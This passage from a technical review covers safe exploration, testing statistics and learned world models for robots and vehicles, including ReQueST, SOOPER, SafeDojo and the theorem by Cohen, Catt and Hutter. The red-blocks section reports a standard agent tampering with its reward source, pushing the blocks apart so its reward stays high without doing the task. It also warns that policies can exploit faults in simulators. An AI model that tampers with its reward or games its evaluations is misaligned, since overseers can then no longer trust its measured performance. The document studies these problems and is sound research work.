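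$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left(c_k + \beta\,\sigma_k\right)\right].$$

Here $c_k$ is the predicted cost at step $k$ from now and $\sigma_k$ the model's uncertainty, which counts as an additional cost. If $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, the agent may take the action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s,a) < d.$$

If the cost so far, the predicted further cost and the uncertainty penalty add up to more than the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and the model predicts a further cost of 3 with an uncertainty penalty of 2. The total is 11, so the agent may not proceed. The set of permitted behaviours grows as the model improves. If more data later reduces the penalty to 0.5, for example, the total falls to 9.5 and the agent may take the same action.

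The agent practises inside the learned model between real episodes. A simulated trajectory ends wherever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that this policy would then earn. This rewards the agent for finding routes that achieve more without triggering a takeover. The simulated rewards also include a bonus for uncertainty, where MOPO applies a penalty, so the agent prefers to visit places where it can learn something. Pessimistic cost estimates keep this exploration within the budget.

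Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the budget. After $N$ episodes, this loss is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ were constant, a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the average loss per episode to a tenth.

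The proofs require strong assumptions. The noise in the environment must follow a bell curve, and similar states and actions must have similar consequences, costs and rewards, within known limits. These conditions fit a cliff edge badly, because moving one centimetre can make the difference between standing and falling. The dynamics must belong to a class of smooth functions of known maximum complexity, and the model's uncertainty must cover its true error. Finally, the cautious policy must stay within the budget under every dynamics model that the initial knowledge allows, so much of the safety problem must already be solved before the agent starts to explore.

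The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks, for which the assumptions are hard to verify. SOOPER nevertheless stayed within the budget throughout training in all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. At the end of training, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed safe. It also worked with camera images in a pole-balancing task, and with a cautious policy trained by a version of MOPO on 2 million recorded transitions.

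Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout training. This is unusual evidence that learning can continue safely on physical hardware. However, the budget limits the expected total cost, so it can permit occasional collisions. Wendl and colleagues list two open problems: setting stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets between episodes.

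SOOPER also needs a cost for every real step, which a program supplies in these experiments. In the hardest version of safe exploration, a model trained on people's judgements would have to supply that cost. An agent trained with ReQueST might then serve as the cautious policy, but its planner would first have to account for uncertainty in the dynamics, because a plan that is safe under one learned model may be unsafe under another that fits the recordings equally well.

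## Testing the agent and reading the results

An agent can fail even if its dynamics model, reward model and planner each look good separately, so developers have to test the complete system. Rahtz and colleagues did this in the 3D arena, which stood in for the real world. A fall there does no damage, so they could run thousands of episodes and count the violations.

For each of the arena's six versions, the researchers trained three reward models on the same human curves, starting from different random weights. They ran the agent five times with each reward model, with 100 episodes per run, for a total of 15 runs and 1,500 episodes per version. All 15 runs used the same dynamics model.

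The standard agent in the comparison was R2D2, which learns by trial and error and received the true rewards. Rahtz and colleagues trained it ten times, stopped each run when performance levelled off, and examined the run's last 100 test episodes. They ran the random agent ten times for 100 episodes each.

### Falls and apples at the cliff edge

| Agent | What it learned from | Apples eaten (of 3) | Falls |
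|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | human recordings and reward curves | 2 | in training, 3 to 20 times fewer than the standard agent |
| Standard | true rewards in the arena | 3 | in training, more than 900 even in the best case |
| Random | nothing | 1 | in about half of its test episodes |

The number of falls means little without the number of apples eaten, because an agent that stood still would never fall. The ReQueST agent ate twice as many apples as the random agent and, according to Rahtz and colleagues, made very few safety errors once deployed. It ate one apple fewer than the standard agent, which had the true rewards and could practise in the arena for as long as it needed.

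The paper describes the result as an order-of-magnitude reduction in unsafe behaviour, but a factor of three is well short of that. The standard agent's only incentive to avoid the edge was a penalty of 1 for each fall, so the ratio measures the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Rahtz and colleagues say that constrained reinforcement learning with a learned constraint would be an invaluable comparison, but they did not test it.

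### Tampering with the red blocks

In the dangerous blocks arena, the standard agent barely did the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. Eating an apple then made no visible difference to the reward, so the agent could not learn to do it. The ReQueST agent was the only one that could perform the task.

Part of the difference comes from where each agent got its rewards. The standard agent received them through the blocks, with no penalty for touching them. The ReQueST agent planned with its reward model, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It only had to avoid bumping into them on the way to the apples, and it learned to do this from the low scores people gave near the blocks. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to the smaller arenas, where the blocks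 are hard to avoid.

ReQueST both removed the incentive to tamper and taught the agent to stay away from the blocks, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Penalising the standard agent for touching the blocks would not have been a simple fix, because the agent would have received the penalty through those same blocks.

### Which violations to count

All of ReQueST's violations during training were the contractors' mistakes. If the standard agent falls 900 times, 3 to 20 times fewer falls means the contractors fell between 45 and 300 times. When Rahtz and colleagues describe the number of violations as close to zero, they are leaving these falls out or assuming that more careful people would not fall. Removing the recordings of falls before training does not lower the count, because the falls have already happened.

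Leaving human accidents out of the count is reasonable if the developers record people at work who would have had the same accidents anyway. If the developers pay people to explore near a cliff, every fall results from the method and should be counted. It also matters who is at risk. A contractor at a keyboard is in no danger, but someone who drives a real car to collect data may be. 45 crashes of an occupied car could be worse than 900 crashes of an empty one.

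The count also omits any violations that occurred while the researchers ran agents in the arena to choose the reward model's settings. A developer who did this with a robot would be running badly tuned agents in the real world, and any accidents should be counted. The standard agent also needed trial runs to choose its settings, so the omission does not clearly favour either method. But it is more serious for ReQueST, which is meant to make such runs unnecessary.

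Rahtz and colleagues briefly tried an alternative that needs no real runs. They used the dynamics model to make videos of moving from far away straight up to an apple, carefully drew the reward curves for these videos themselves, and planned to test reward models on them. They gave up because they would have had to repeat the work for all six versions of the arena, but they think it would probably have been the most principled solution.

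Extra violations after deployment can eventually outnumber those avoided in training. Suppose ReQueST causes 300 falls in training instead of 900, but its agent then falls in 0.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.1 per cent for the fully trained standard agent. At a difference of 0.4 percentage points, the extra falls equal the 600 avoided in training after 150,000 episodes, or about 26 days of continuous operation at 15 seconds per episode. A fair comparison therefore has to account for how long the agent will be in use.

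### What a test without failures shows

As with the clips that people judge, if $n$ independent episodes contain no violations, the violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. The table shows this bound for the arena, where a 15-second episode takes about 15 minutes to run.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Time to run them one after another | Average operating time between violations at this rate |
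|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 99 | 25 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 75 hours | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 31 days | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 312 days | 42 hours |

An agent that completes 100 episodes without a fall may still fall every eight or nine minutes on average. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a fall, and at that rate an agent running continuously would still fall roughly every two days. If the agent falls once during the test, the 95 per cent limit on the rate rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, and the developers would need about 47,000 episodes to establish the same limit.

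The episodes must also be independent, and the answer to whether they are depends on what the developers want to know. If all 1,500 episodes for one version of the arena were clean, they would limit the average violation rate of those particular agents to 0.2 per cent. A developer who wants to repeat the training procedure needs to know how often it produces a safe agent, and for that question the number of trained models matters more than the number of episodes. If three reward models out of three lead to safe agents, the limit on the share that do not is

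$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63.$$

The procedure could therefore have passed even if it produced unsafe reward models more than half the time. The study provides even less evidence about differences between dynamics models, because it used only one per version in the main tests.

Summary statistics can hide rare failures too. Rahtz and colleagues averaged the results of each run, then reported the median and quartiles across runs. If 12 of the 15 runs had no falls, the median and both quartiles would be zero, however many falls there were in the other three. The median and quartiles are a sensible way to describe typical performance, but a safety test should also report the worst run.

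The tests also covered a narrow range of situations. In the cliff edge arena, the agent always started in one of four places, facing the centre, and the two open apples appeared in a fixed set of eight places. Clean episodes of this kind, no matter how many, give little evidence of how the agent would behave if it were switched on at the edge, facing outwards.

Choosing an agent by its test results weakens the evidence further. Suppose a developer tests 20 agents for 100 episodes each, and every agent has a true fall rate of 4 per cent. Each agent has less than a 2 per cent chance of completing its test without a fall, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 29 per cent. The developer would pick that agent and wrongly conclude that its fall rate is below 3 per cent. Testing the chosen agent again on new episodes corrects the error, but these episodes must also take place in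 the real environment.

### Testing inside the learned model

Developers could avoid most of these real episodes if they could run them in the dynamics model instead. Rahtz and colleagues think this is possible in principle, but their model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough.

A better model would still have a serious weakness as a test if the agent also used it for planning. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible plans lead to a fall, and that the model predicts 90 of these falls and misses 10. For plans picked at random, it detects 90 per cent of falls. But the agent rejects the 90 plans that it expects to end in a fall, and chooses from the remaining 910. If it is equally likely to choose any of them, its real chance of falling is 10 in 910, or 1.1 per cent. A test inside the same model shows no falls, because the agent has already rejected every plan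 for which the model predicts one.

Such a test can still reveal faults in the planner. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead may detect a cliff too late to stop, and a simulation of the full episode would show the fall if the dynamics model predicts cliffs correctly. A person watching the simulation can also notice bad behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. The test cannot reveal hazards that the dynamics model fails to predict.

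Wang and colleagues conclude that the value of testing in a model depends on how independent the model is of the system under test, and on whether the simulated conditions cover those in which the system will operate. In the example, a second model that also misses 10 per cent of falls, but independently of the first, would predict about nine of the ten falls the first missed. If both models learned from the same recordings, they may well miss the same falls, so an independent test needs different data as well as a different network.

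### Finding the cause of a failure

When a deployed agent fails, developers can use its models to help find out why. Rahtz and colleagues start the dynamics model from the real situation in which the agent went wrong, steer with a keyboard, and watch a graph of the predicted reward. For example, if the agent stopped just short of an apple, they can steer through the last few steps in the model. The dynamics model is at fault if the image breaks up on the way, and the reward model is at fault if the apple stays clear but the predicted reward does not rise.

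The researchers also inspect the plans the agent rejected. They used this to explain why it once turned away from an apple in plain view. If none of the 128 plans had led to the apple, the search would have caused the mistake.

Using these methods, they found that the reward model rarely failed to respond to a clearly visible apple. More often, the predicted reward fluctuated as the images shimmered, failed to rise steadily as the agent approached, or stayed too low to trigger the programmed bonus. They suspect that the dynamics model's poor images caused most of these errors, but could not rule out inconsistent curves from the contractors as a cause.

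The same approach works for a safety violation. Developers can put the actions that the agent took before a fall into the dynamics model and look at the prediction:

- If the video shows no fall, the dynamics model has to improve.
- If it shows the fall but the reward model scores it well, people need to judge more examples of this kind.
- If it shows the fall with a low score, the developers should check whether the planner had a better option and whether the benefits it expected were large enough to outweigh the penalty.

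The dynamics model may also have predicted the fall only when the agent could no longer avoid it, so developers should start the prediction from several earlier moments. Developers can run these checks only after an accident has happened.

### Testing robots in video models

Robot developers have begun to use learned models for testing on a larger scale. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. They further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings so that it could predict the views of four cameras from the current images and the planned movements. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movements, then receives new predictions, and this repeats for a total of eight seconds. A person then judges whether the robot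 completed the task.

Unlike a planner, which chooses actions using its own model, these policies choose actions without consulting Veo, so they do not select ones that look good because of Veo's errors.

The researchers compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In familiar conditions, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, probably because it simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

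They then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a more familiar banana.

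### What agreement with real trials measures

Most studies of this kind report two measures, which the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 if the predicted success rates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the real ones. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) looks for pairs of policies that the model puts in the wrong order. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and there are $n$ policies, then

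$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \left|R_i - R_j\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the model ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\right].$$

Suppose three policies actually succeed in 80, 60 and 30 per cent of trials, but the model's ranking swaps the first two. Those two policies each contribute 0.2 and the third contributes nothing, so the MMRV is 0.13, compared with 0 for a perfect ranking.

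For the four kinds of changed scene, Choromanski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. With only four points, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Neither measure is suitable for judging rare accidents. If three policies cause accidents in 1, 2 and 3 per cent of episodes and the model predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, the correlation is 1 even though the predicted rates are ten times too low. The MMRV stays small when the model ranks two policies in the wrong order if both have low accident rates. For example, if one policy has an accident in 0.1 per cent of episodes and another in 1 per cent, and the model ranks the second as safer, the MMRV calculated from the share of episodes without an accident is only 0.009.

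According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a test in a world model should reproduce a policy's risk profile as well as success rates and rankings. But the paper's central measure is the correlation between predicted and real success rates, which can be high even if the model gets the risks wrong.

### Newer models and their errors

Several models from 2026 agree more closely with real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model of failures as well as successes. Its predicted success rates for six policies, each run in 90 real sessions, had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates and an MMRV of 0.002. However, the model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy could not react to the predicted images. This is a good test of the predictions, but it does not show how an untried policy would respond to them.

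*ProWorld* (2026) lets the policy react and predicts the robot's joint positions, which many policies need as input. It reached a correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. The two results are not directly comparable because the policies and tasks differed.

The direction of the error varies between models, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction to a new one. Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, while Bardhan and colleagues found that robots did better in both of their video models than in reality, even after extra training had reduced the visual errors. They ran only five real trials per task and policy, so one trial could change a result considerably. Optimism is the more dangerous error when the model is supposed to warn of accidents.

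*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this optimism across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The line that best fitted the older models' predictions was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{real success} + 0.087.$$

A policy that always fails gets an estimated success rate of almost 9 per cent, mainly because the models showed failed grasps as successful. Training aimed at this fault reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The new model's overall bias was only 0.4 points because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. The reference results came from a conventional simulator, so the experiment does not show how well the model predicts results on real robots. Even an error of 7 points is far too large to distinguish an accident rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000.

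The judge can also introduce errors. People scored the Veo videos, while *OSCAR* (2026), which compares seven policies in 65 real sessions, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* use the language model GPT-5 as the judge. Automatic judges make large tests practical, but only if they recognise failures. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a check of an automatic judge on 48 real episodes, half of them failures. Even if a judge correctly identified all 24 failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 12 per cent. It may also do worse on generated videos, which contain faults that real ones do not.

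Good agreement may not carry over to a new policy either. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misjudge one that enters new states or exploits a fault in the model. Developers who repeatedly use a video model's scores to improve a policy risk producing such a policy, even if it never plans with the model.

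### Low accident rates still require real trials

A short calculation shows how far simulated episodes can replace real ones. Pair each real episode with a simulated one that starts in the same situation. Let $p_{\text{missed}}$ be the probability that the real episode contains an accident and the simulated one does not. Every real accident either also appears in the simulation or is missed, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + p_{\text{missed}}.$$

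A million simulated episodes without an accident limit $p_{\text{sim}}$ to about three in a million. But only real trials can measure how often the simulation misses an accident, and 100 real trials without a missed accident limit $p_{\text{missed}}$ to about 3 per cent. The limit on the real accident rate is therefore still about 3 per cent, and more simulation does not lower it unless the developers have other grounds for trusting the model's predictions of accidents.

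Simulation is much more useful for finding hazards, because a single confirmed accident shows that a policy needs changing. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a danger, such as a knife or a person's hand, and paired them with ambiguous instructions. They kept only the cases where neither the image nor the instruction alone was enough to determine the safe action. They also left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, since a separate filter can reject those without simulation.

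In one simulated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. They recommend combining many simulated tests with a few careful ones on hardware.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a video model can expose a danger before anyone gets hurt. The paper gives examples of hazards the model predicted correctly, but no rates for false alarms or missed dangers. To estimate the rate of missed dangers, the researchers would also have to rebuild scenes where the simulated robot behaved safely.

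## Limits on robots and vehicles

Rahtz and colleagues did not determine what would go wrong with their method on a physical robot. They tested it in a simulated arena where almost anyone could move around safely, people could see the danger approaching, and the physics stayed the same after training. Many physical tasks lack at least one of these advantages.

### Skills that few people have

Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to predict how much data a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need. Helicopter aerobatics is an extreme case because the recordings have to include the manoeuvres, which few people can fly.

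A pilot who performed ten three-second rolls an hour would produce 30 seconds of relevant data per hour. At that rate, matching the arena's 46 hours of recorded movement would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time flying. A single manoeuvre covers a smaller range of states than the arena and would probably need much less data. But recordings of good rolls would provide little information about bad ones, and flying bad ones on purpose could kill the pilot.

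Learned dynamics models have nevertheless worked on helicopters. Rahtz and colleagues cite 2010 work by Abbeel, Coates and Ng, in which a helicopter performed aerobatics by following a set trajectory. A model for this task needs to cover fewer situations than a model for ReQueST, which has to predict the results of many alternative behaviours, including bad ones.

Rahtz and colleagues suggest pretraining on other data to reduce the burden on experts. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, supports this idea because its model needed a record of the players' actions for only a small part of the video. The model still needed footage of each unfamiliar region, so a helicopter model would probably need footage of the manoeuvres, including some that went wrong.

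### Dangers without a warning zone

The reward model in the arena could learn from the approach to the edge, but there is no similar warning before a robot drops a porcelain cup on a stone floor, because the last image before the gripper opens looks like any other image of a cup in a closed gripper.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the robot may not need to recognise the danger if it stays close to behaviour that people rated highly, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This approach fails when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

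Their other suggestion, practising with plastic cups, works only if the plastic cup behaves like the porcelain one in the ways that matter. A two-fingered gripper holds a cup of mass $m$ if

$$2\mu F \ge mg,$$

where $F$ is the force of each finger, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A plastic cup of 50 grams with $\mu = 0.5$ needs about 0.5 newtons per finger. A porcelain cup of 350 grams with $\mu = 0.3$ needs 5.7. A robot that has learned from plastic cups that 2 newtons is plenty will drop the porcelain one.

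Developers could make the plastic cup heavier and smoother. They could also have the robot practise with the porcelain cup over thick foam, which would keep the grip realistic without damaging the cup when it falls. People would then mark the moment the cup starts to slip as unsafe, so the dynamics model would not have to predict that the cup breaks. Such substitutes are harder to find when the danger is to a person.

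### Training a robot to avoid obstacles in a video model

*SafeDojo* tests a related method on physical robots. It trains vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy practises entirely inside a video model. A simulator supplies the collision recordings and labels them, so nobody has to judge the trajectories.

From each starting image, the policy generates 16 candidate trajectories in chunks of eight steps. One network scores the predicted frames for success at the task. Another looks at the current state and the next eight actions and estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so a long safe stretch cannot hide a short collision. Training then compares each trajectory with the rest of its group:

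$$A = A^r - \eta A^c.$$

Here $A^r$ and $A^c$ are the number of standard deviations by which a trajectory's reward and cost exceed the group's averages. Training makes trajectories with a positive $A$ more likely. The weight $\eta$ rises when the average cost is above 0.2 and falls when it is below. If a trajectory is one standard deviation above average in reward and two above in cost, $A$ is 0.6 when $\eta = 0.2$, so training makes the trajectory more likely despite the risk. When $\eta = 0.6$, $A$ is −0.2 and training makes it less likely.

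The simulated test has 16 tasks and two arrangements of obstacles. In the original arrangement the obstacle is close to the target object, and in the new one it is further away but in the robot's path. None of the policies trained on the new arrangement. The table compares SafeDojo with a policy that only imitated collision-free demonstrations and with SafeVLA, which learns by constrained trial and error. Each collision-free figure is the average over the 16 tasks.

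| Test | Measure | Imitation | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, original obstacles | task completed without collision | 39.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| | no collision, task completed or not | 63.9% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Simulation, new obstacles | task completed without collision | 43.4% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| | no collision, task completed or not | 70.6% | 75.9% | 73.8% |
| Real robot arms | task completed without collision | 10% | 36% | 70% |

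With the original obstacles, SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA comes mostly from completing more tasks, since it avoids collisions only slightly more often. With the new obstacles, the advantage disappears, and SafeDojo collides a little more often than SafeVLA. In both arrangements, more than a quarter of SafeDojo's simulated episodes include a collision. AEGIS, a filter that uses the scene's geometry, kept 82 and 89 per cent of episodes free of collisions, but the robot completed only about a third of the tasks with it.

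SafeDojo's clearest benefit in simulation is that it needs few collisions to learn. Its models used 750 trajectories with collisions for each group of four tasks, while one of the final SafeVLA policies had accumulated 4,282.

The hardware results are stronger. On five tabletop tasks with a box in the way, each tried ten times, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the box, compared with 18 for SafeVLA. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of them, while SafeDojo touched it in three of the 38 it completed. SafeDojo and WoVR differ in other ways too, so the safety constraint may not explain the whole difference. However, on one simulated task, removing SafeDojo's safety network reduced safe completions from 48 to 38 per cent.

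This result is good evidence that a policy can learn to avoid obstacles on a real arm without any real collisions in its training data, but not that its accident rate is low. The paper does not report whether the robot touched the box in the 12 trials it failed to complete, so between 3 and 15 trials could have involved a collision. The box also stood still, and the labels recorded whether the robot touched something but not how hard.

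### Wear, weather and other people

The results with the new obstacles suggest how easily a learned advantage can disappear when conditions change. Physical machines face such changes constantly. A car that brakes from speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is about 29 metres on a dry road with $\mu = 0.7$ and 51 metres on a wet one with $\mu = 0.4$. A dynamics model trained only in dry weather would predict that the car stops 22 metres too early. Worn tyres cause the same kind of error more gradually.

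Whether the error is dangerous depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a choice that matters for safety. They compare a reference model $M$ with an altered model $M'$:

$$\text{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbb{1}\left[G(M, z, \mathcal{A}) \ne G(M', z, \mathcal{A})\right].$$

Here $z$ is the current state, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible plans, and $G$ lists the judgements that matter, such as which plans are safe and which is safest. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, both the wet-road and the dry-road model predict that the car can stop in time, so the error doesn't affect the decision. At 40 metres, the dry-road model wrongly predicts that braking is enough. Developers should therefore test changed conditions in situations where a small difference would change the decision, because an average error over ordinary driving would mostly miss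 these situations.

A vehicle can detect some changes by comparing its predictions with what happens, as Cao and Bansal's filter did on a slippery surface. Developers can retrain the model on new data, but an update can make it worse at something it used to predict well. They need to test each new version before release and keep the old one as a fallback.

Other people are harder to predict than friction. Suppose half the drivers in the next lane would let a car merge. Human drivers can often tell which ones would, perhaps from a slight slowing or a glance, and merge only in front of them. In recordings of human driving, every merge therefore ends with the other driver giving way, and a model that misses the cue learns that merging makes people give way. An agent that relies on this model will pull out in front of an unwilling driver half the time. The model's predictions fail because the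 agent chooses when to merge differently from the human drivers, even though the other drivers behave as before. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish changes in the environment from shifts that the policy itself causes.

People may also adapt to the machine. Pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always stops may begin to step in front of it, and no recording made before its release could show this. Developers could release a few robots at low speed first and record how people respond.

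### What the sensors miss

The merging example is partly a sensor problem, since a camera may not capture the cue that the human drivers used. Two situations can also look identical but require different actions. An opaque mug looks the same from the side whether it is empty or full of hot coffee, but it is safe to tip only when empty. Wang and colleagues use the term *state aliasing* for cases where the model's internal state fails to separate two such situations. More video from the same camera would not help, but a force sensor in the robot's wrist could weigh the mug.

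Late data can be just as misleading. If a car moves at 20 metres per second and its latest image is 0.2 seconds old, the car has moved four metres since the image was taken. Sensors that are not synchronised can also give conflicting readings. If the camera lags the laser scanner by 0.1 seconds, a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second appears in two places 60 centimetres apart.

Engineers can protect against some hidden hazards without predicting them. Suppose a car can see only 10 metres of road before a blind corner, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop within the visible stretch, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

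$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} \le 10,$$

which limits it to about 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h. This works for any stationary obstacle, including kinds missing from the recordings. It does not help against a child who runs out from behind a parked car, and the designers must know that the corner is there.

### Learned driving simulators and the evidence behind them

One attraction of a learned driving simulator is that it could produce dangerous scenes that are rare in recordings. Two quantities determine how much such scenes contribute to the accident rate:

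$$\text{crashes per kilometre} = \sum_i f_i \, p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how often scene $i$ occurs per kilometre on real roads and $p_i$ the probability that the car crashes in it. Suppose that a child runs into the road in front of the car once in 10 million kilometres, and that the car hits the child in 20 per cent of simulated cases. This adds one crash per 50 million kilometres. If real children jump back less often than simulated ones and the true share is 60 per cent, the rate is three times as high. A simulator can generate the scene a million times without improving the estimate of $f_i$, and its estimate of $p_i$ is only as good as its simulated people. A convincing video is evidence of neither.

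Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence that help separate claims about such systems from measured results. *Model-level* evidence concerns how accurate predictions are, and *planning-level* evidence concerns how those predictions affect the choice of plans. *Behaviour-level* evidence comes from actions a system has carried out, in simulation or on hardware. *Operational* evidence concerns continued use, including whether monitoring, repairs and updates work.

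Wang and colleagues use the driving model OccWorld as an example. It predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Its developers evaluated both these predictions (model-level evidence) and the path it planned for the car (planning-level evidence). The planning test was offline, so no car drove the planned path. If the planned path differs from the recorded one, such a test cannot show how other drivers would have responded. Wang and colleagues conclude that these results do not establish that a car would drive safely with the model.

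Their review, which covers 163 works available up to September 2026, finds similar gaps for other failures that occur without an attacker.

| Source of failure | What experiments have shown | What they have not established |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | larger errors and worse behaviour in the tasks studied | how often this causes accidents in real use |
| Changed conditions | sensitivity to new dynamics and backgrounds | how severe the resulting hazards are |
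| Late or missing observations | effects on behaviour | physical harm from sensors that are out of step |
| Limited memory | differences in recall between model designs | errors that build up in deployed systems |
| Wrong confidence estimates | worse planning or performance | whether estimates are reliable for rare hazards |

There is therefore direct evidence that these problems exist and affect behaviour in experiments, but not about accident rates in everyday use. Wang and colleagues also report that few studies trace an error from the prediction to its consequences. SafeDojo tested behaviour on hardware, but with only 50 short trials per method and a stationary box, so its results reveal little about months of use in a changing building.

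### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

More data and better sensors would reduce these practical problems, but another limit would remain even with perfect sensors and unlimited computing power. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an agent that explores enough to become optimal everywhere will eventually cause any disaster that remains within its reach.

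The theorem concerns agents that never return to a starting point. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$, and let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the average future reward it can expect from policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

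in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Here $V^*_\nu$ is the best value achievable from the agent's current position. This is a modest standard in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit meets it as long as no other policy could do better from inside the pit.

The proof also assumes that the agent's expected reward in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the *No Heaven* assumption. Suppose an agent gives up a plan after trying it 50 times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has observed so far, and in which the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it cannot give up the plan. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent tries every computable plan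 infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

If one of these plans has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which approaches zero. The only alternative is that the disaster becomes inaccessible, so that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities with a fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". A robot locked in a padded room, for example, can no longer reach the cliff. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

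The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it does not apply to agents that can rule out some environments in advance. In practice, it means a safe agent has to leave some possibilities untested. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it. ReQueST also leaves some possibilities untested. If people give a low score to a predicted fall, the planner avoids it, so the agent never learns whether it would have been harmless. This protects the agent only when the model predicts the fall.

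### What a mentor can guarantee

Cohen and colleagues' own solution is Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. It lets a mentor choose the next actions when it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise pursues reward according to its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues see one advantage in this over having a person block dangerous actions. A mentor may never attempt a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, even if the mentor would not recognise the danger when another agent attempted it. This is also an advantage over having people judge videos.

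Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the environment and the mentor, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0,$$

so in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The mentor's policy has to be among those that Mentee considers possible, and rewards in the distant future must count for little.

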